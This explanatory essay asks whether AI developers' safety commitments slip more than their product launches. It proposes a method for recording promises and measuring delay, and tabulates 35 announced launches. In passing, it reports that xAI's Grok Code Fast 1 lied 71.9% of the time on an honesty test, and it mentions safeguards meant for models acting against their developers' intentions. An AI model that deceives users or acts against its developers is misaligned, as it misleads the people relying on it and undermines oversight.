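# Do AI developers' safety commitments slip more than their product launches?

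## What AI companies promise, and when it falls due

Companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, make two kinds of public promise. They tell customers and investors which models and features are coming, and roughly when. They also tell governments and the public that, to prevent serious harm, they will test those models for dangerous abilities, publish the results, let outsiders check the work, and in some cases hold a model back. Critics accuse the companies of keeping to the product schedule while the safety work falls behind. Testing that accusation requires dated records of both kinds of promise, but safety promises seldom include a date.

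A product promise names a model or feature and a time, which may be a day, a season or only "the coming weeks". Such promises sometimes slip. In 2024 Google showed Project Astra, a prototype app that recognises what a user is looking at and answers questions about it. Fast Company Middle East reported that Google had planned to launch something like it that year, then moved the launch to 2025.

A launch can also have more than one date. The Chinese developer Moonshot announced its model Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and opened access through hosted servers the same day. Eleven days later, it published the weights, the trained numbers that let others run the model on their own machines. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a study of such releases, recommends logging announcement, hosted access and weights separately for this reason. It also lists models whose weights came out on the day of the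 announcement, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek's R1. A company that announces a model only when it is ready may never have set a public deadline it could miss, which makes its product record look better.

### Five forms of safety promise

The broadest safety promise is to have a safety framework, a published policy on how the company tests its models for severe risks and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. In these documents, an evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave, such as whether it gives real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. According to a UK government announcement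 at the time, leading developers without a framework promised at the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish one before the next summit, in France in February 2025. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how these documents change, counts twelve developers that have published one.

Other promises fall due with each new model. Developers have said they will test a new model before release and publish a system card (also called a model card) describing its abilities, tests, risks and safeguards. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025. On April 9, Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Fortune* that its safety report was still missing.

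Companies also promise to let outsiders check them. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for a third party to review, about once a year, whether the company followed the policy's main procedures. In September 2026, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were still discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before deployment, according to Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026).

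Promises of resources or research are closer to product plans because they name a piece of work to finish. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, originally included launching "moonshot" research projects on information security. Anthropic reported on April 2, 2026 that it had launched them, a little over five weeks after it announced the roadmap.

The last form is the pledge to stop, which can require the most sacrifice from a company. In August 2025 xAI pledged in a published framework not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on the test, and argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher, who reports this in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, objects that a model acting on its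 own in software is, if anything, riskier.

### Where safety promises come from, and why few have a date

Some of these promises began as voluntary agreements with governments, chiefly the White House commitments of 2023 and the Seoul commitments of 2024. Others appear only in a company's own policy. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has also required large developers to publish a framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act contains similar duties, as does the European Union's Code of Practice for companies that sign it. Developers still largely decide what they commit to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, but that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

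A promise with a calendar date is easy to check. In October 2025, OpenAI signed an agreement with California's attorney general over its corporate restructuring. One term required OpenAI's nonprofit parent, within a year, to add a director who does not sit on the company's board. Paul Christiano joined on September 9, 2026. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which OpenAI's critics compiled, acknowledges that the appointment came about six weeks before the deadline but calls it the bare minimum. The promise concerns governance and relates only indirectly to safety work.

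Most safety promises depend on conditions rather than dates. Anthropic (2026) explains that it built its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on if-then commitments because the policy had to deal with risks that did not exist yet. If a model passed a certain level of ability, Anthropic would apply stricter safeguards. Nobody could predict when that would happen, and Anthropic left the safeguards for the highest levels largely undefined.

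A system card is naturally due at launch, since there is nothing to report on until there is a model. If the launch slips by three months, the card's deadline moves with it, so the safety team isn't late. The company breaks its promise only if it launches without the card, and launch is when the commercial reasons for not waiting are strongest. A comparison should therefore check whether the card was out on launch day, because average delays in days would miss most of what matters.

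Companies also usually decide for themselves whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic found its preset thresholds far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models came to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that it was high. Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards in such cases as a precaution. Even so, an outsider would have no clear date on which the promise fell due.

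Vague wording also makes commitments hard to assess. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) had to turn eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators to score companies, because the original text gave no criteria for deciding whether a company had done enough. Stelling and colleagues found the same problem in twelve safety frameworks, where phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" often qualify the most significant actions.

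A minority of safety promises have deadlines, and these are the closest match to a product's launch date. Anthropic's current policy calls for a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Under SB 53, a developer that materially changes its framework has thirty days to publish the new text with a justification. Signatories of the EU code have five business days to send each update to the EU's AI Office.

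### Three views of the record

The companies' most forceful critics have been two nonprofits, the Midas Project, which logs changes to their safety policies, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk and grades developers. Gallagher, presenting the Midas Project's findings, writes that when a safety commitment conflicts with releasing a model, companies seem to put the release first. She blames this less on negligence than on a system in which companies write their own rules, judge their own compliance and lose ground to rivals if they pause.

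Gallagher's cases are of different kinds, and xAI's is the clearest. OpenAI's concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that the company released in February 2026 and rated as highly capable in cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that this rating should have triggered safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developers' intentions. OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguous, and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that can also work on their own for long stretches. They disagree about what OpenAI promised. In Anthropic's case, the company withdrew its pledge to pause when it rewrote the RSP in February 2026.

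The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+. The experts concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause, and that the stated commitments of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI were a poor guide to their practice.

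The grades are weaker evidence of broken promises than they look. The panel marked companies against absolute standards of good practice, so a company that promised little and kept every promise would still get a poor mark. Cumming (2025) announced the previous edition in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, but the shortfall described in the text is against "emerging global standards". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* adds that several panel members are well known for their concern about advanced AI. Another watchdog's list, ControlAI's *Artificial Guarantees*, mostly compares executives' statements on risk and regulation with their companies' lobbying. That may expose hypocrisy, but few of the entries involve anything that could be delivered late.

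Only safety promises whose deadline or triggering event has passed can be used to test the watchdogs' charge. The charge is supported if companies kept those promises less often than product promises from the same period. The support would be stronger if the failures clustered around launches, with the model released on time and the safety report missing.

The companies answer that they keep most of their promises and disclose when they change or miss one. Anthropic's review of its first year under the RSP, published in October 2024, lists a small number of lapses. In one, the company finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month interval ended. It then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. Supporters can call the delay trivial and the report candid, but critics can object that the company missed a deadline and then doubled the time allowed.

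Anthropic defends the larger rewrite of 2026 in the same spirit. It argues that one company alone might be unable to meet some of the old requirements, and that it chose to say so before reaching them. It describes the new version's roadmap goals as "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and has promised to grade itself on them publicly. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, partly agrees. Its *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company will not follow in practice, but warns that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own. There is also dispute over how openly companies revise their commitments. Across all the revisions studied, Zhu found that three quarters of the traced changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Zhu also found that developers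 were more likely to leave a weakening out of their own account of a revision than a strengthening.

The companies have a better case on testing than the watchdogs' tone suggests. *Silent Updates* (2026), a study of how nine AI providers disclose changes to their models, found that seven publish numerical safety results and six document substantial new testing at major releases. Developers have also held back some launches. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages during 2019, starting with the smallest version, because it feared misuse of the larger ones (*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, 2019). In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each limited access to certain models to selected organisations. The evidence that would most strengthen the companies' case is safety deadlines met about as often as product deadlines, revisions published well before the old promise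 fell due, and launches postponed on safety grounds after a date had been announced.

A third view is that dates slip in every technology, and that these two sets of promises are too different to compare. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who publishes a yearly scorecard of technology predictions, writes that dates for human spaceflight keep slipping and were probably too optimistic to begin with. He is not writing about safety promises, but the same point applies to them. A research goal announced years ahead should slip more than a feature announced when it is nearly finished, regardless of which one concerns safety.

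Outsiders can also check product launches more easily than safety work, much of which happens inside the company. Wang and colleagues gave no credit where they found no public document, and they acknowledge that a company may have done the work without publishing it. Their average score of 53% across sixteen companies therefore measures demonstrated compliance, and true compliance may be higher. This third view would look right if safety and product promises of similar difficulty, made equally far in advance, slipped by similar amounts. It would also be more plausible if the result reversed depending on how one counted the vague and rewritten promises.

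No published study appears to have compared AI developers' record on safety commitments with their record on product launches. Wang and colleagues scored only safety promises, and Zhu compared successive versions of safety frameworks. The largest dataset on launches is in GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which covers 375 model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. GovAI found that 11% of them reached the EU late or not at all, mostly for regulatory reasons. But it measured delay from the American release, not from the company's announced date, so a model released a year behind schedule but on the same day everywhere would count as on time.

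## How to record promises and measure delay

A fair comparison needs a single record of product launch promises and safety commitments, with the same rules applied to both. Whoever compiles it should set the rules before looking up how the promises turned out, because it is hard to interpret a loosely worded promise neutrally once you know the outcome.

The work goes in this order:

1. Collect promises from primary pages: the companies' own posts, policies and signed agreements, and public statements by their executives.
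2. Log the first public wording of each promise, the day it appeared, and the date or event by which it falls due. A sentence that promises three things gets three rows. A promise that an executive repeats in ten interviews gets one.
3. Write down what will count as delivery. For a model, that could be the day the public can use it or the day the public can download its weights. For a safety framework, it is the day the company publishes a document containing the parts it said would be there.
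4. Log the day of delivery. If nothing has arrived by the day the record closes, log that.
5. Subtract the promised date from the delivery date to get the slip.

The reason the company gave for any change of date and the number of days' notice it gave are also worth recording in their own columns, although no formula uses them.

Call the promised date P, the delivery date D, and the day the record closes C. Then:

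slip = D − P

on-time rate = (promises with P no later than C that the company delivered in full by P) ÷ (all promises with P no later than C)

median slip = the slip of the middle promise, once all the promises already due are ranked from earliest to latest

share never delivered = (promises that fell due at least a year before C and have no full delivery by C) ÷ (all promises that fell due at least a year before C)

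The on-time rate includes a promise only once its due date has passed, even if the company delivered early. If a company promises a report for next spring and publishes it this autumn, counting it now would inflate the rate, because early successes would be included before any promise due next spring could fail. The median is safer than the mean because a single promise that runs a year late can raise the mean by months. The one-year wait in the last formula is a convention, but some wait is needed because it is too soon to say "never" when a promise is a month overdue.

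If a promise depends on an event, P is the date of that event, such as launch day for a system card. A recurring duty, such as Anthropic's report on model risks every three to six months, gets a new row each time it falls due. One company with a frequent duty could then account for most of the safety rows, so it is better to calculate each company's rate before averaging across companies.

The samples will be small. If a company kept five of ten promises on time, a standard 95% confidence interval for its underlying on-time rate would run from about 24% to 76%. If it kept 60% of its product promises and 40% of its safety promises on time, with ten of each, the difference could easily be due to chance.

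### Which date counts, and what counts as delivery

Suppose a company announces a model for June, postpones it to August and then to October, and ships it in October. The slip is four months from the first promised date and zero from the latest. The first date is the better default, because otherwise a company could erase any delay by announcing it. There are also reasons to measure from the latest date. Early dates are often guesses, customers plan around the last date they heard, and a company should be free to say that a safety project is harder than it thought. The record can keep every date in the row, with slip from the first date as the headline figure. Slip from the latest date shows how well companies forecast when they are nearly finished.

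Whoever records the promises has to convert vague wording into an earliest and a latest date. For example, "the coming weeks" could mean two to eight weeks after the statement, and "the coming months" could mean two to six months. A season could cover three full calendar months, so summer in the northern hemisphere would run from June 1 to August 31, and "early summer" would mean June. Other limits would be just as defensible, as long as the recorder sets them once and uses them for both product and safety promises.

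The main measure of delay should count from the latest day the promise's wording allows, because until then the company can reasonably say the promise isn't due. This favours vague promises. A company that says "this year" in January gets eleven months longer than one that says "this month". Recomputing the on-time rate from the earliest days shows how much of a good record depends on loose wording.

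Only full delivery should count towards the on-time rate. Partial credit would require someone to decide how much each missing part matters, and people who disagree about the risks of AI will disagree about that. Moonshot opened Kimi K3 through hosted servers eleven days before releasing its weights, so the delivery date depends on which of the two the company had promised. Partial delivery should be recorded in a separate column with its own date. Otherwise a framework that lacks one promised chapter would look the same as no framework at all.

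Leaked dates are harder to classify. They often reveal a company's real plan, and executives sometimes want them to get out, but the company never promised to meet them. Journalists also pursue launch dates much harder than safety teams' deadlines, so counting leaked dates with official ones would add more missed dates for products than for safety work and make products look worse than they are. Leaked dates belong in the record, but they should be labeled as leaks and excluded from the headline rate.

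### Promises that are still open

Some promises will be overdue and still undelivered on the day the record closes. Statisticians call these entries censored, because the delay is at least the number of days overdue so far but its final length is unknown. Leaving them out makes developers' delays look shorter than they are.

An average that leaves out unfinished projects understates how long projects take. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their honours theses. The 33 who finished took 55.5 days on average. That average excludes the other four, who still had not finished two semesters later, when the researchers stopped keeping records. If all four had handed in their theses on that last day, roughly 240 days after the survey, the average would have been about 75 days, so the true figure must be higher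 than that.

A survival curve, a tool from medical statistics, gives the share of promises still undelivered a given number of days after they fell due. It includes each open promise for as long as someone has tracked it. For each day on which a promise is delivered, the compiler calculates the fraction of promises open and under observation just before that day that were not delivered on it, then multiplies these fractions together. In symbols, S(t) is the product of (1 − d/n) over all delivery days up to t, where d is the number delivered on a day and n is the number open and under observation just before it.

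In an example with eight promises, all past their due dates, three were kept on time and three were kept 20, 60 and 100 days late. The other two are still open, 30 and 200 days overdue.

| Days past due | Open and under observation | Delivered that day | Share still undelivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 3 | 5/8 = 62.5% |
| 20 | 5 | 1 | 62.5% × 4/5 = 50% |
| 60 | 3 | 1 | 50% × 2/3 = 33.3% |
| 100 | 2 | 1 | 33.3% × 1/2 = 16.7% |

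The number in the second column drops from five to three between day 20 and day 60 because one promise arrived and observation of another ended at day 30 while it was still open. At 60 days, the undelivered share on the curve is 33%. Ignoring the two open promises would give one in six, or 17%, and assuming that neither had arrived by day 60 would give three in eight, or 38%. The median among the six delivered promises is 10 days, while the curve reaches 50% at day 20. The on-time rate, three in eight, needs no such correction because whether a promise arrived by its due date is known as soon as that date has passed.

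The method assumes that a promise no longer tracked would have been delivered about as fast as the others still open when tracking stopped. This is reasonable for promises that were still open when the record ended, but wrong for promises the company withdrew, since companies are most likely to withdraw the ones they were going to miss. A withdrawn promise should stay on the curve as undelivered to the end and count in the share never delivered.

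### What the record leaves out

Companies outside AI also commonly announce a product only on the day it ships, which leaves no deadline to miss. For *When Is a Preannounced New Product Likely to Be Delayed?* (2004), Wu, Balasubramanian and Mahajan surveyed senior marketing managers at hardware, software and telecommunications businesses. Of the 201 who replied, 82 had not announced any product before its launch in the previous two years.

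Launches announced only on the day they ship should be left out of the on-time rate, because they were never promised. Including them can decide the result. Suppose a company has twenty launches, twelve of them announced on the day and four of the other eight late. Its on-time rate is 50% if only the eight with a prior date count, and 80% if all twenty do. The same rule has to apply to safety work, so an evaluation that nobody was expecting shouldn't count as a deadline met, even if it is useful.

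Lists of broken promises have a different gap, because an organisation that exists to catch AI companies out has little reason to log the commitments they keep. Its list can show that failures happened but not how often. Companies' own publicity is skewed towards the promises they keep. Lu, Kim and Jiang, in *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, looked for press releases about targets that companies had set themselves for 2020. They found a dozen about targets met and none about targets missed. Journalists covered only three of the 88 missed targets. Both problems can be avoided by listing the promises first, from documents written when the companies made them, and only then looking for the outcome of each one.

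Some promises will have no public record of whether the company kept them. That counts as a failure if the company promised to publish something, but it could have kept a promise to do something internally, such as test a model for dangerous abilities, without outsiders knowing. Those internal promises should be marked "unknown", which turns the on-time rate into a range. With five promises kept, two broken and three unknown, the rate is between 50% and 80%. The range will usually be wider for safety than for products, since anyone can check whether a model is on sale. If the two ranges overlap, the public evidence isn't enough to tell which record is worse.

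### One product through all the rules

OpenAI's 2025 open-weights model is a good test because the press widely described it as delayed and the company gave a different reason for each delay. It was to be OpenAI's first language model with downloadable weights since GPT-2.

The first public date for OpenAI's open-weight language model was vague. On March 31, 2025, chief executive Sam Altman said OpenAI was planning to release it in the coming months, according to Reuters' *OpenAI plans to release open-weight language model in coming months* (2025). On April 23, TechCrunch's *OpenAI seeks to make its upcoming ‘open’ AI model best-in-class* (2025) gave the plan more loosely, as sometime that year, but also cited unnamed sources who said the company was aiming for early summer. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI’s first open model in five years is coming*, repeated the early summer target two days later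 and credited TechCrunch, so the two articles are one piece of evidence.

On June 10 Altman posted that people should expect the model "later this summer but not june". He said the research team had done something "unexpected and quite amazing" that needed more time, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is delaying its next model* (2025). On July 11 he announced a second delay. OpenAI had planned to launch the following week but needed time "to run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas", and did not know how long that would take. BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* (2025) quotes both posts. OpenAI released the model in two sizes on August 5, according to its *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025).

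News reports get some dates wrong even in this short history. The Decoder's *OpenAI postpones open-weight AI until summer* dates the original announcement to April, which is at least a day late. BGR writes that OpenAI first promised the model for the summer, but Reuters reported a broader window at the time. BGR also dates Altman's two posts to June 11 and July 12, probably because of time zones. A record that measures delay in days therefore needs sources beyond news reports and one time zone throughout.

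The table applies the conventions above. A positive number means late.

| Date used | Promised window | Slip from latest day | Slip from earliest day |
|---|---|---|---|
| First official wording, "coming months" | May 31 to September 30 | −56 | +66 |
| Looser version, "sometime this year" | March 31 to December 31 | −148 | +127 |
| Leaked date, "early summer" | June 1 to June 30 | +36 | +65 |
| Altman's June post, "later this summer but not June" | July 1 to August 31 | −26 | +35 |
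| Plan disclosed in July, "next week" | July 14 to July 20 | +16 | +22 |

The headline rule measures delay from the latest day that the first official wording allows. Under this rule, a launch known for being delayed twice came out eight weeks early. That result looks perverse, and it depends on how many months we allow for "the coming months." If the phrase means three months at most, the promise fell due on June 30 and the model was 36 days late, the same delay as when measured from the leaked date.

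June should count as a leaked date rather than an official one, even though Altman more or less confirmed the June plan when he ruled it out in a post that month, and The Decoder gives the original target as before the end of June. A company has a reason to confirm a leaked date when it is about to miss it, and much less reason when it is about to meet it. If leaked dates become official only when they are missed, the record will include late launches and leave out punctual ones. The row should therefore show a launch that was on time by the official wording, 36 days late by the leaked date, and postponed twice in public. The July plan should stay out of the headline for the same reason, since Altman disclosed that date only while cancelling it.

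The latest-date rule gives an unclear answer here. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) reported no new date after the July post. OpenAI met its June promise of "later this summer" with 26 days to spare if that promise still stood, but it had no date left to miss if the July post cancelled the promise. A compiler who stopped recording on July 15 would have had a censored entry, with the model 15 days past the leaked date and still unreleased.

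Delivery is easy to score. OpenAI had promised an open-weights reasoning model, and on August 5 anyone could download one. TechCrunch's sources had also said the company wanted the model to beat other open reasoning models on benchmarks, but that was a second-hand report of an ambition and shouldn't affect whether the launch counts as complete.

This row is most relevant to safety because of the reasons given for the delays. Of the 36-day slip, measured from June 30, the first 14 to 20 days came before the planned July launch, and Altman attributed them to the research team's discovery. He attributed the remaining 16 to 22 days to safety tests. On OpenAI's account, then, about half of the slip was for safety reasons. Altman's June post gave 20 days' notice, counted to the end of June, and his July post gave three, counted to the start of the planned launch week.

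The record should keep the company's stated reason for a delay in one column and independent evidence for it in another. BGR points out that Altman never explained what the discovery was. The second reason has more support. OpenAI says it trained a version of the larger model on biology and cybersecurity data, as an attacker might, and that the model still fell short of the "high" capability level in the company's Preparedness Framework. Three outside expert groups reviewed the method, and OpenAI adopted many of their recommendations. But the launch page doesn't date any of this work, so we can't tell how much of it happened in the extra weeks.

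The launch also adds two rows on the safety side. The first is for the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which OpenAI published on August 5, the same day as the models, so its slip is zero. The second is for a promise OpenAI made that day, when it opened a contest with a $500,000 prize fund for people who find safety flaws in the models. It said it would publish a report and a set of test data when the contest ended. That promise is tied to an event instead of a date, and its row stays open until the contest is over.

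### What counts as normal lateness

An on-time rate of 40% could be unusually low or ordinary, depending on how often similar promises are met on time. *Planning for the planning fallacy* describes a way to judge this, which psychologists call the outside view: treat a project as one of a class of similar projects and look at how long those usually take. No single class outside AI matches both model launches and safety commitments. The closest match for launches is announced technology products, and the closest for safety commitments is companies' voluntary environmental targets.

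The best figures for products come from the survey by Wu and colleagues. They mailed questionnaires to senior marketing managers in business units with at least 250 employees and asked about the most recent product each had announced in advance. Of the 113 usable answers, 80 (71%) described a product that missed its announced date. These products were 9.3 weeks late on average, ranging from one week to a year. If the punctual products count as zero, the average delay across all 113 is about 6.6 weeks. By that standard, OpenAI's 36 days would be a fairly short delay.

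Delays were longer when the product was more innovative and when the firm had announced it to answer or forestall a competitor. They were shorter when senior managers stressed the date and when departments worked well together. AI developers often announce innovative products with a rival in mind, so on this evidence their launches should run late fairly often, even when no one is unusually careless.

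The survey has weaknesses. Only 16% of the managers replied, they reported on their own firms, and the study is more than twenty years old. Some of the products were hardware, which takes longer to release than a model on a company's own servers. But other evidence also shows frequent delays. Wu and colleagues cite a study by Bayus, Jain and Rao of 123 important software products announced between 1985 and 1995, of which 47% were more than three months late.

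The planning fallacy helps to explain such figures. It is the habit of believing that one's own project will go to plan while knowing that most similar projects ran late. In a study by Buehler and colleagues, thesis students expected to finish in 33.9 days on average, but only 11 of the 37 finished by the date they had predicted. Fewer than half finished even by the date they had given for the case where everything went as badly as it could. Missed dates are therefore weak evidence of bad faith, since people also miss dates they sincerely believe in.

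A second experiment comes closer to comparing companies' own goals with deadlines set by others. Students predicted when they would finish everyday tasks, and 62 of them had a school project with an external deadline. About 81% of those students met the deadline, but only 39% finished by their own predicted date. Part of the gap arose because the deadlines allowed more time. On average, the students predicted they would finish in 5.9 days and took 11.0, while the deadlines were 12.9 days away. Any comparison between AI companies' legal deadlines and voluntary goals therefore has to account for how much time each allowed. The experiments covered individual students' private forecasts over days or weeks, so we can't use them to predict how often companies will keep public promises on time.

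The emissions targets are closer to safety commitments in the ways that matter most, because companies chose them voluntarily, announced them to a public that could not easily check them, and mostly reported the results themselves. In a 2025 study in *Nature Climate Change*, Lu, Kim and Jiang searched for the outcomes at 1,041 firms with a target due in 2020. They found that 633 firms had met their targets, classed 88 as having failed, and could find no outcome for the other 320.

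Leaving out the 320 gives a success rate of 88%, counting them all as failures gives 61%, and counting them all as successes gives 92%. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) describes how a target can disappear. In 2017 the airline Finnair said it would cut the intensity of its carbon emissions by about 17% from 2013 levels by 2020. Its financial statements for 2020 did not mention the target, and the company had set two new ones for 2025 and 2045. Someone who looked only at Finnair's current goals would find nothing overdue. This is the main reason to record a promise's original wording when it appears.

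Companies released 29% of the announced products on time and met at least 61% of the emissions targets. This difference isn't good evidence that companies take voluntary public commitments more seriously than product launches. Firms choose their own emissions targets and can pick ones they expect to hit, and the 2020 pandemic cut many firms' emissions without any effort on their part. A product either ships or doesn't, and competition pushes companies to announce ambitious dates. The same problem would arise within AI if a company promised easy safety work and hard products. The emissions study also can't be used to measure delay, because it records whether a firm had reached its target in 2020, not how many months later the other firms reached theirs.

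These studies also suggest why safety promises might slip more than product dates. Wu and colleagues cite Hendricks and Singhal's finding that 101 firms lost an average of 5.25% of their market value when they announced product delays. Lu and colleagues found no significant market reaction or loss in environmental ratings when firms missed their emissions targets, even though the media and rating agencies had rewarded them for setting those targets. The two studies cover different firms and decades, so the contrast is only suggestive. If AI safety promises work the same way, a company gets most of the credit when it makes a promise and loses little by missing it, while a late product costs it money straight away.

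## Checking announced launch dates

AI developers have met a little over half of the launch dates they announced. The table below covers 35 promises by seven companies, for launches that were due or took place between 2024 and 2026, and excludes leaked dates. The deadline for each promise is the last day that its first public wording allows.

Some wording needs limits beyond those in the earlier examples. "Early" means the first ten days of a month or the first three months of a year, "around" a date allows three days either way, and "just after" allows a week. "A couple of weeks" means two, while "a few weeks" and "shortly after" allow eight, the same as "the coming weeks". These limits were set after the fact, so a result that depends on a few days deserves little weight. The list is also incomplete, and it probably contains too many misses because delays make news more often than punctual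 launches do.

| Launch | First public promise | Due by | Delivered | Slip (days) | Reason given for delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT Store | Nov 6, 2023: later this month | Nov 30, 2023 | Jan 10, 2024 | +41 | Unexpected events kept staff busy |
| OpenAI: advanced voice mode, first testers | May 13, 2024: coming weeks | Jul 8, 2024 | Jul 30, 2024 | +22 | Refusing certain content; capacity |
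| OpenAI: advanced voice mode, wide release | Jun 25, 2024: the fall | Nov 30, 2024 | Sep 24, 2024 | −67 | |
| OpenAI: Sora | Mar 13, 2024: this year | Dec 31, 2024 | Dec 9, 2024 | −22 | |
| OpenAI: o3-mini | Dec 20, 2024: around the end of January | Feb 3, 2025 | Jan 31, 2025 | −3 | |
| OpenAI: o3 | Dec 20, 2024: shortly after o3-mini | Mar 28, 2025 | Apr 16, 2025 | +19 | Plan to merge it into GPT-5, later reversed |
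| OpenAI: GPT-4.5 | Feb 12, 2025: weeks | Apr 9, 2025 | Feb 27, 2025 | −41 | |
| OpenAI: GPT-5 | Feb 12, 2025: months | Aug 12, 2025 | Aug 7, 2025 | −5 | Harder to integrate than expected |
| OpenAI: o4-mini | Apr 4, 2025: a couple of weeks | Apr 18, 2025 | Apr 16, 2025 | −2 | |
| OpenAI: open-weights model | Mar 31, 2025: coming months | Sep 30, 2025 | Aug 5, 2025 | −56 | Research discovery; safety tests |
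| OpenAI: ChatGPT's adult mode | Oct 14, 2025: December | Dec 31, 2025 | Not by then | Late | Age checks not ready |
| Google: Gemini Ultra for the public | Dec 6, 2023: early next year | Mar 31, 2024 | Feb 8, 2024 | −52 | |
| Google: live camera from Project Astra | May 14, 2024: later this year | Dec 31, 2024 | Mar 23, 2025 | +82 | None |
| Google: Gemini 2.0 Flash, general release | Dec 11, 2024: January | Jan 31, 2025 | Feb 5, 2025 | +5 | None |
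| Google: Gemini 2.5 Flash, general release | May 20, 2025: early June | Jun 10, 2025 | Jun 17, 2025 | +7 | None |
| Anthropic: Claude 3.5 Haiku | Jun 20, 2024: later this year | Dec 31, 2024 | Nov 4, 2024 | −57 | |
| Anthropic: Claude 3.5 Opus | Jun 20, 2024: later this year | Dec 31, 2024 | Never | Late | None |
| Anthropic: much improved models (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | Aug 5, 2025: coming weeks | Sep 30, 2025 | Sep 29, 2025 | −1 | |
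| Meta: largest Llama 3 model | Apr 18, 2024: coming months | Oct 18, 2024 | Jul 23, 2024 | −87 | |
| Meta: first Llama 4 models | Oct 30, 2024: early next year | Mar 31, 2025 | Apr 5, 2025 | +5 | None |
| Meta: first of its 2026 models (Muse Spark) | Jan 28, 2026: coming months | Jul 28, 2026 | Apr 8, 2026 | −111 | |
| Apple: first Apple Intelligence features | Jun 10, 2024: the fall | Nov 30, 2024 | Oct 28, 2024 | −33 | |
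| Apple: ChatGPT inside Siri | Jun 10, 2024: later this year | Dec 31, 2024 | Dec 11, 2024 | −20 | |
| Apple: rebuilt, personalised Siri | Jun 10, 2024: over the next year | Jun 10, 2025 | Not by end of 2025 | Over +204 | Taking longer than expected |
| xAI: Grok 2 | Jul 1, 2024: August | Aug 31, 2024 | Aug 13, 2024 | −18 | |
| xAI: Grok 3 | July 2024: end of year | Dec 31, 2024 | Feb 17, 2025 | +48 | None |
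| xAI: Grok 3.5 | Apr 29, 2025: next week | May 11, 2025 | Never | Late | "Too rough around the edges" |
| xAI: Grok 4 | Jun 27, 2025: just after July 4 | Jul 11, 2025 | Jul 9, 2025 | −2 | |
| xAI: coding model | Jul 9, 2025: August | Aug 31, 2025 | Aug 28, 2025 | −3 | |
| xAI: Grok 4.4 | April 2026: early May | May 10, 2026 | Not by then | Late | None |
| xAI: Grok 4.5 | April 2026: three weeks after Grok 4.4 | May 31, 2026 | Jul 8, 2026 | +38 | None |
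| xAI: Grok 4.6 | July 2026: around August 7 | Aug 10, 2026 | Aug 12, 2026 | +2 | None |
| xAI: Grok 4.7 | July 2026: a few weeks after Grok 4.6 | Oct 2, 2026 | Sep 21, 2026 | −11 | |
| xAI: Grok 5 | 2025: end of year | Dec 31, 2025 | Not by Oct 14, 2026 | Over +287 | None |
| DeepSeek: five code libraries | Feb 21, 2025: next week | Mar 2, 2025 | Feb 28, 2025 | −2 | |

The companies' rates are calculated from the rows. For the median, an undelivered launch counts as later than every delivered one. The last column covers only promises due by December 5, 2025, at least a year before the record closes.

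| Company | Promises due | On time | On-time rate | Median slip (days) | Never delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11 | 7 | 64% | −3 | 0 of 10 |
| xAI | 10 | 4 | 40% | +20 | 1 of 5 |
| Google | 4 | 1 | 25% | +6 | 0 of 4 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 2 | 67% | −1 | 1 of 3 |
| Meta | 3 | 2 | 67% | −87 | 0 of 2 |
| Apple | 3 | 2 | 67% | −20 | 0 or 1 of 3 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 1 | 100% | −2 | 0 of 1 |
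| All | 35 | 19 | 54% | −2 | 2 or 3 of 28 |

The share never delivered is given as a range, 7% to 11%, because the entry for Siri, Apple's voice assistant, covers the product only to the end of 2025. If the 35 rows were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the on-time rate would run from 38% to 70%. The real uncertainty is wider because the rows aren't independent, and one executive's habits can affect ten of them.

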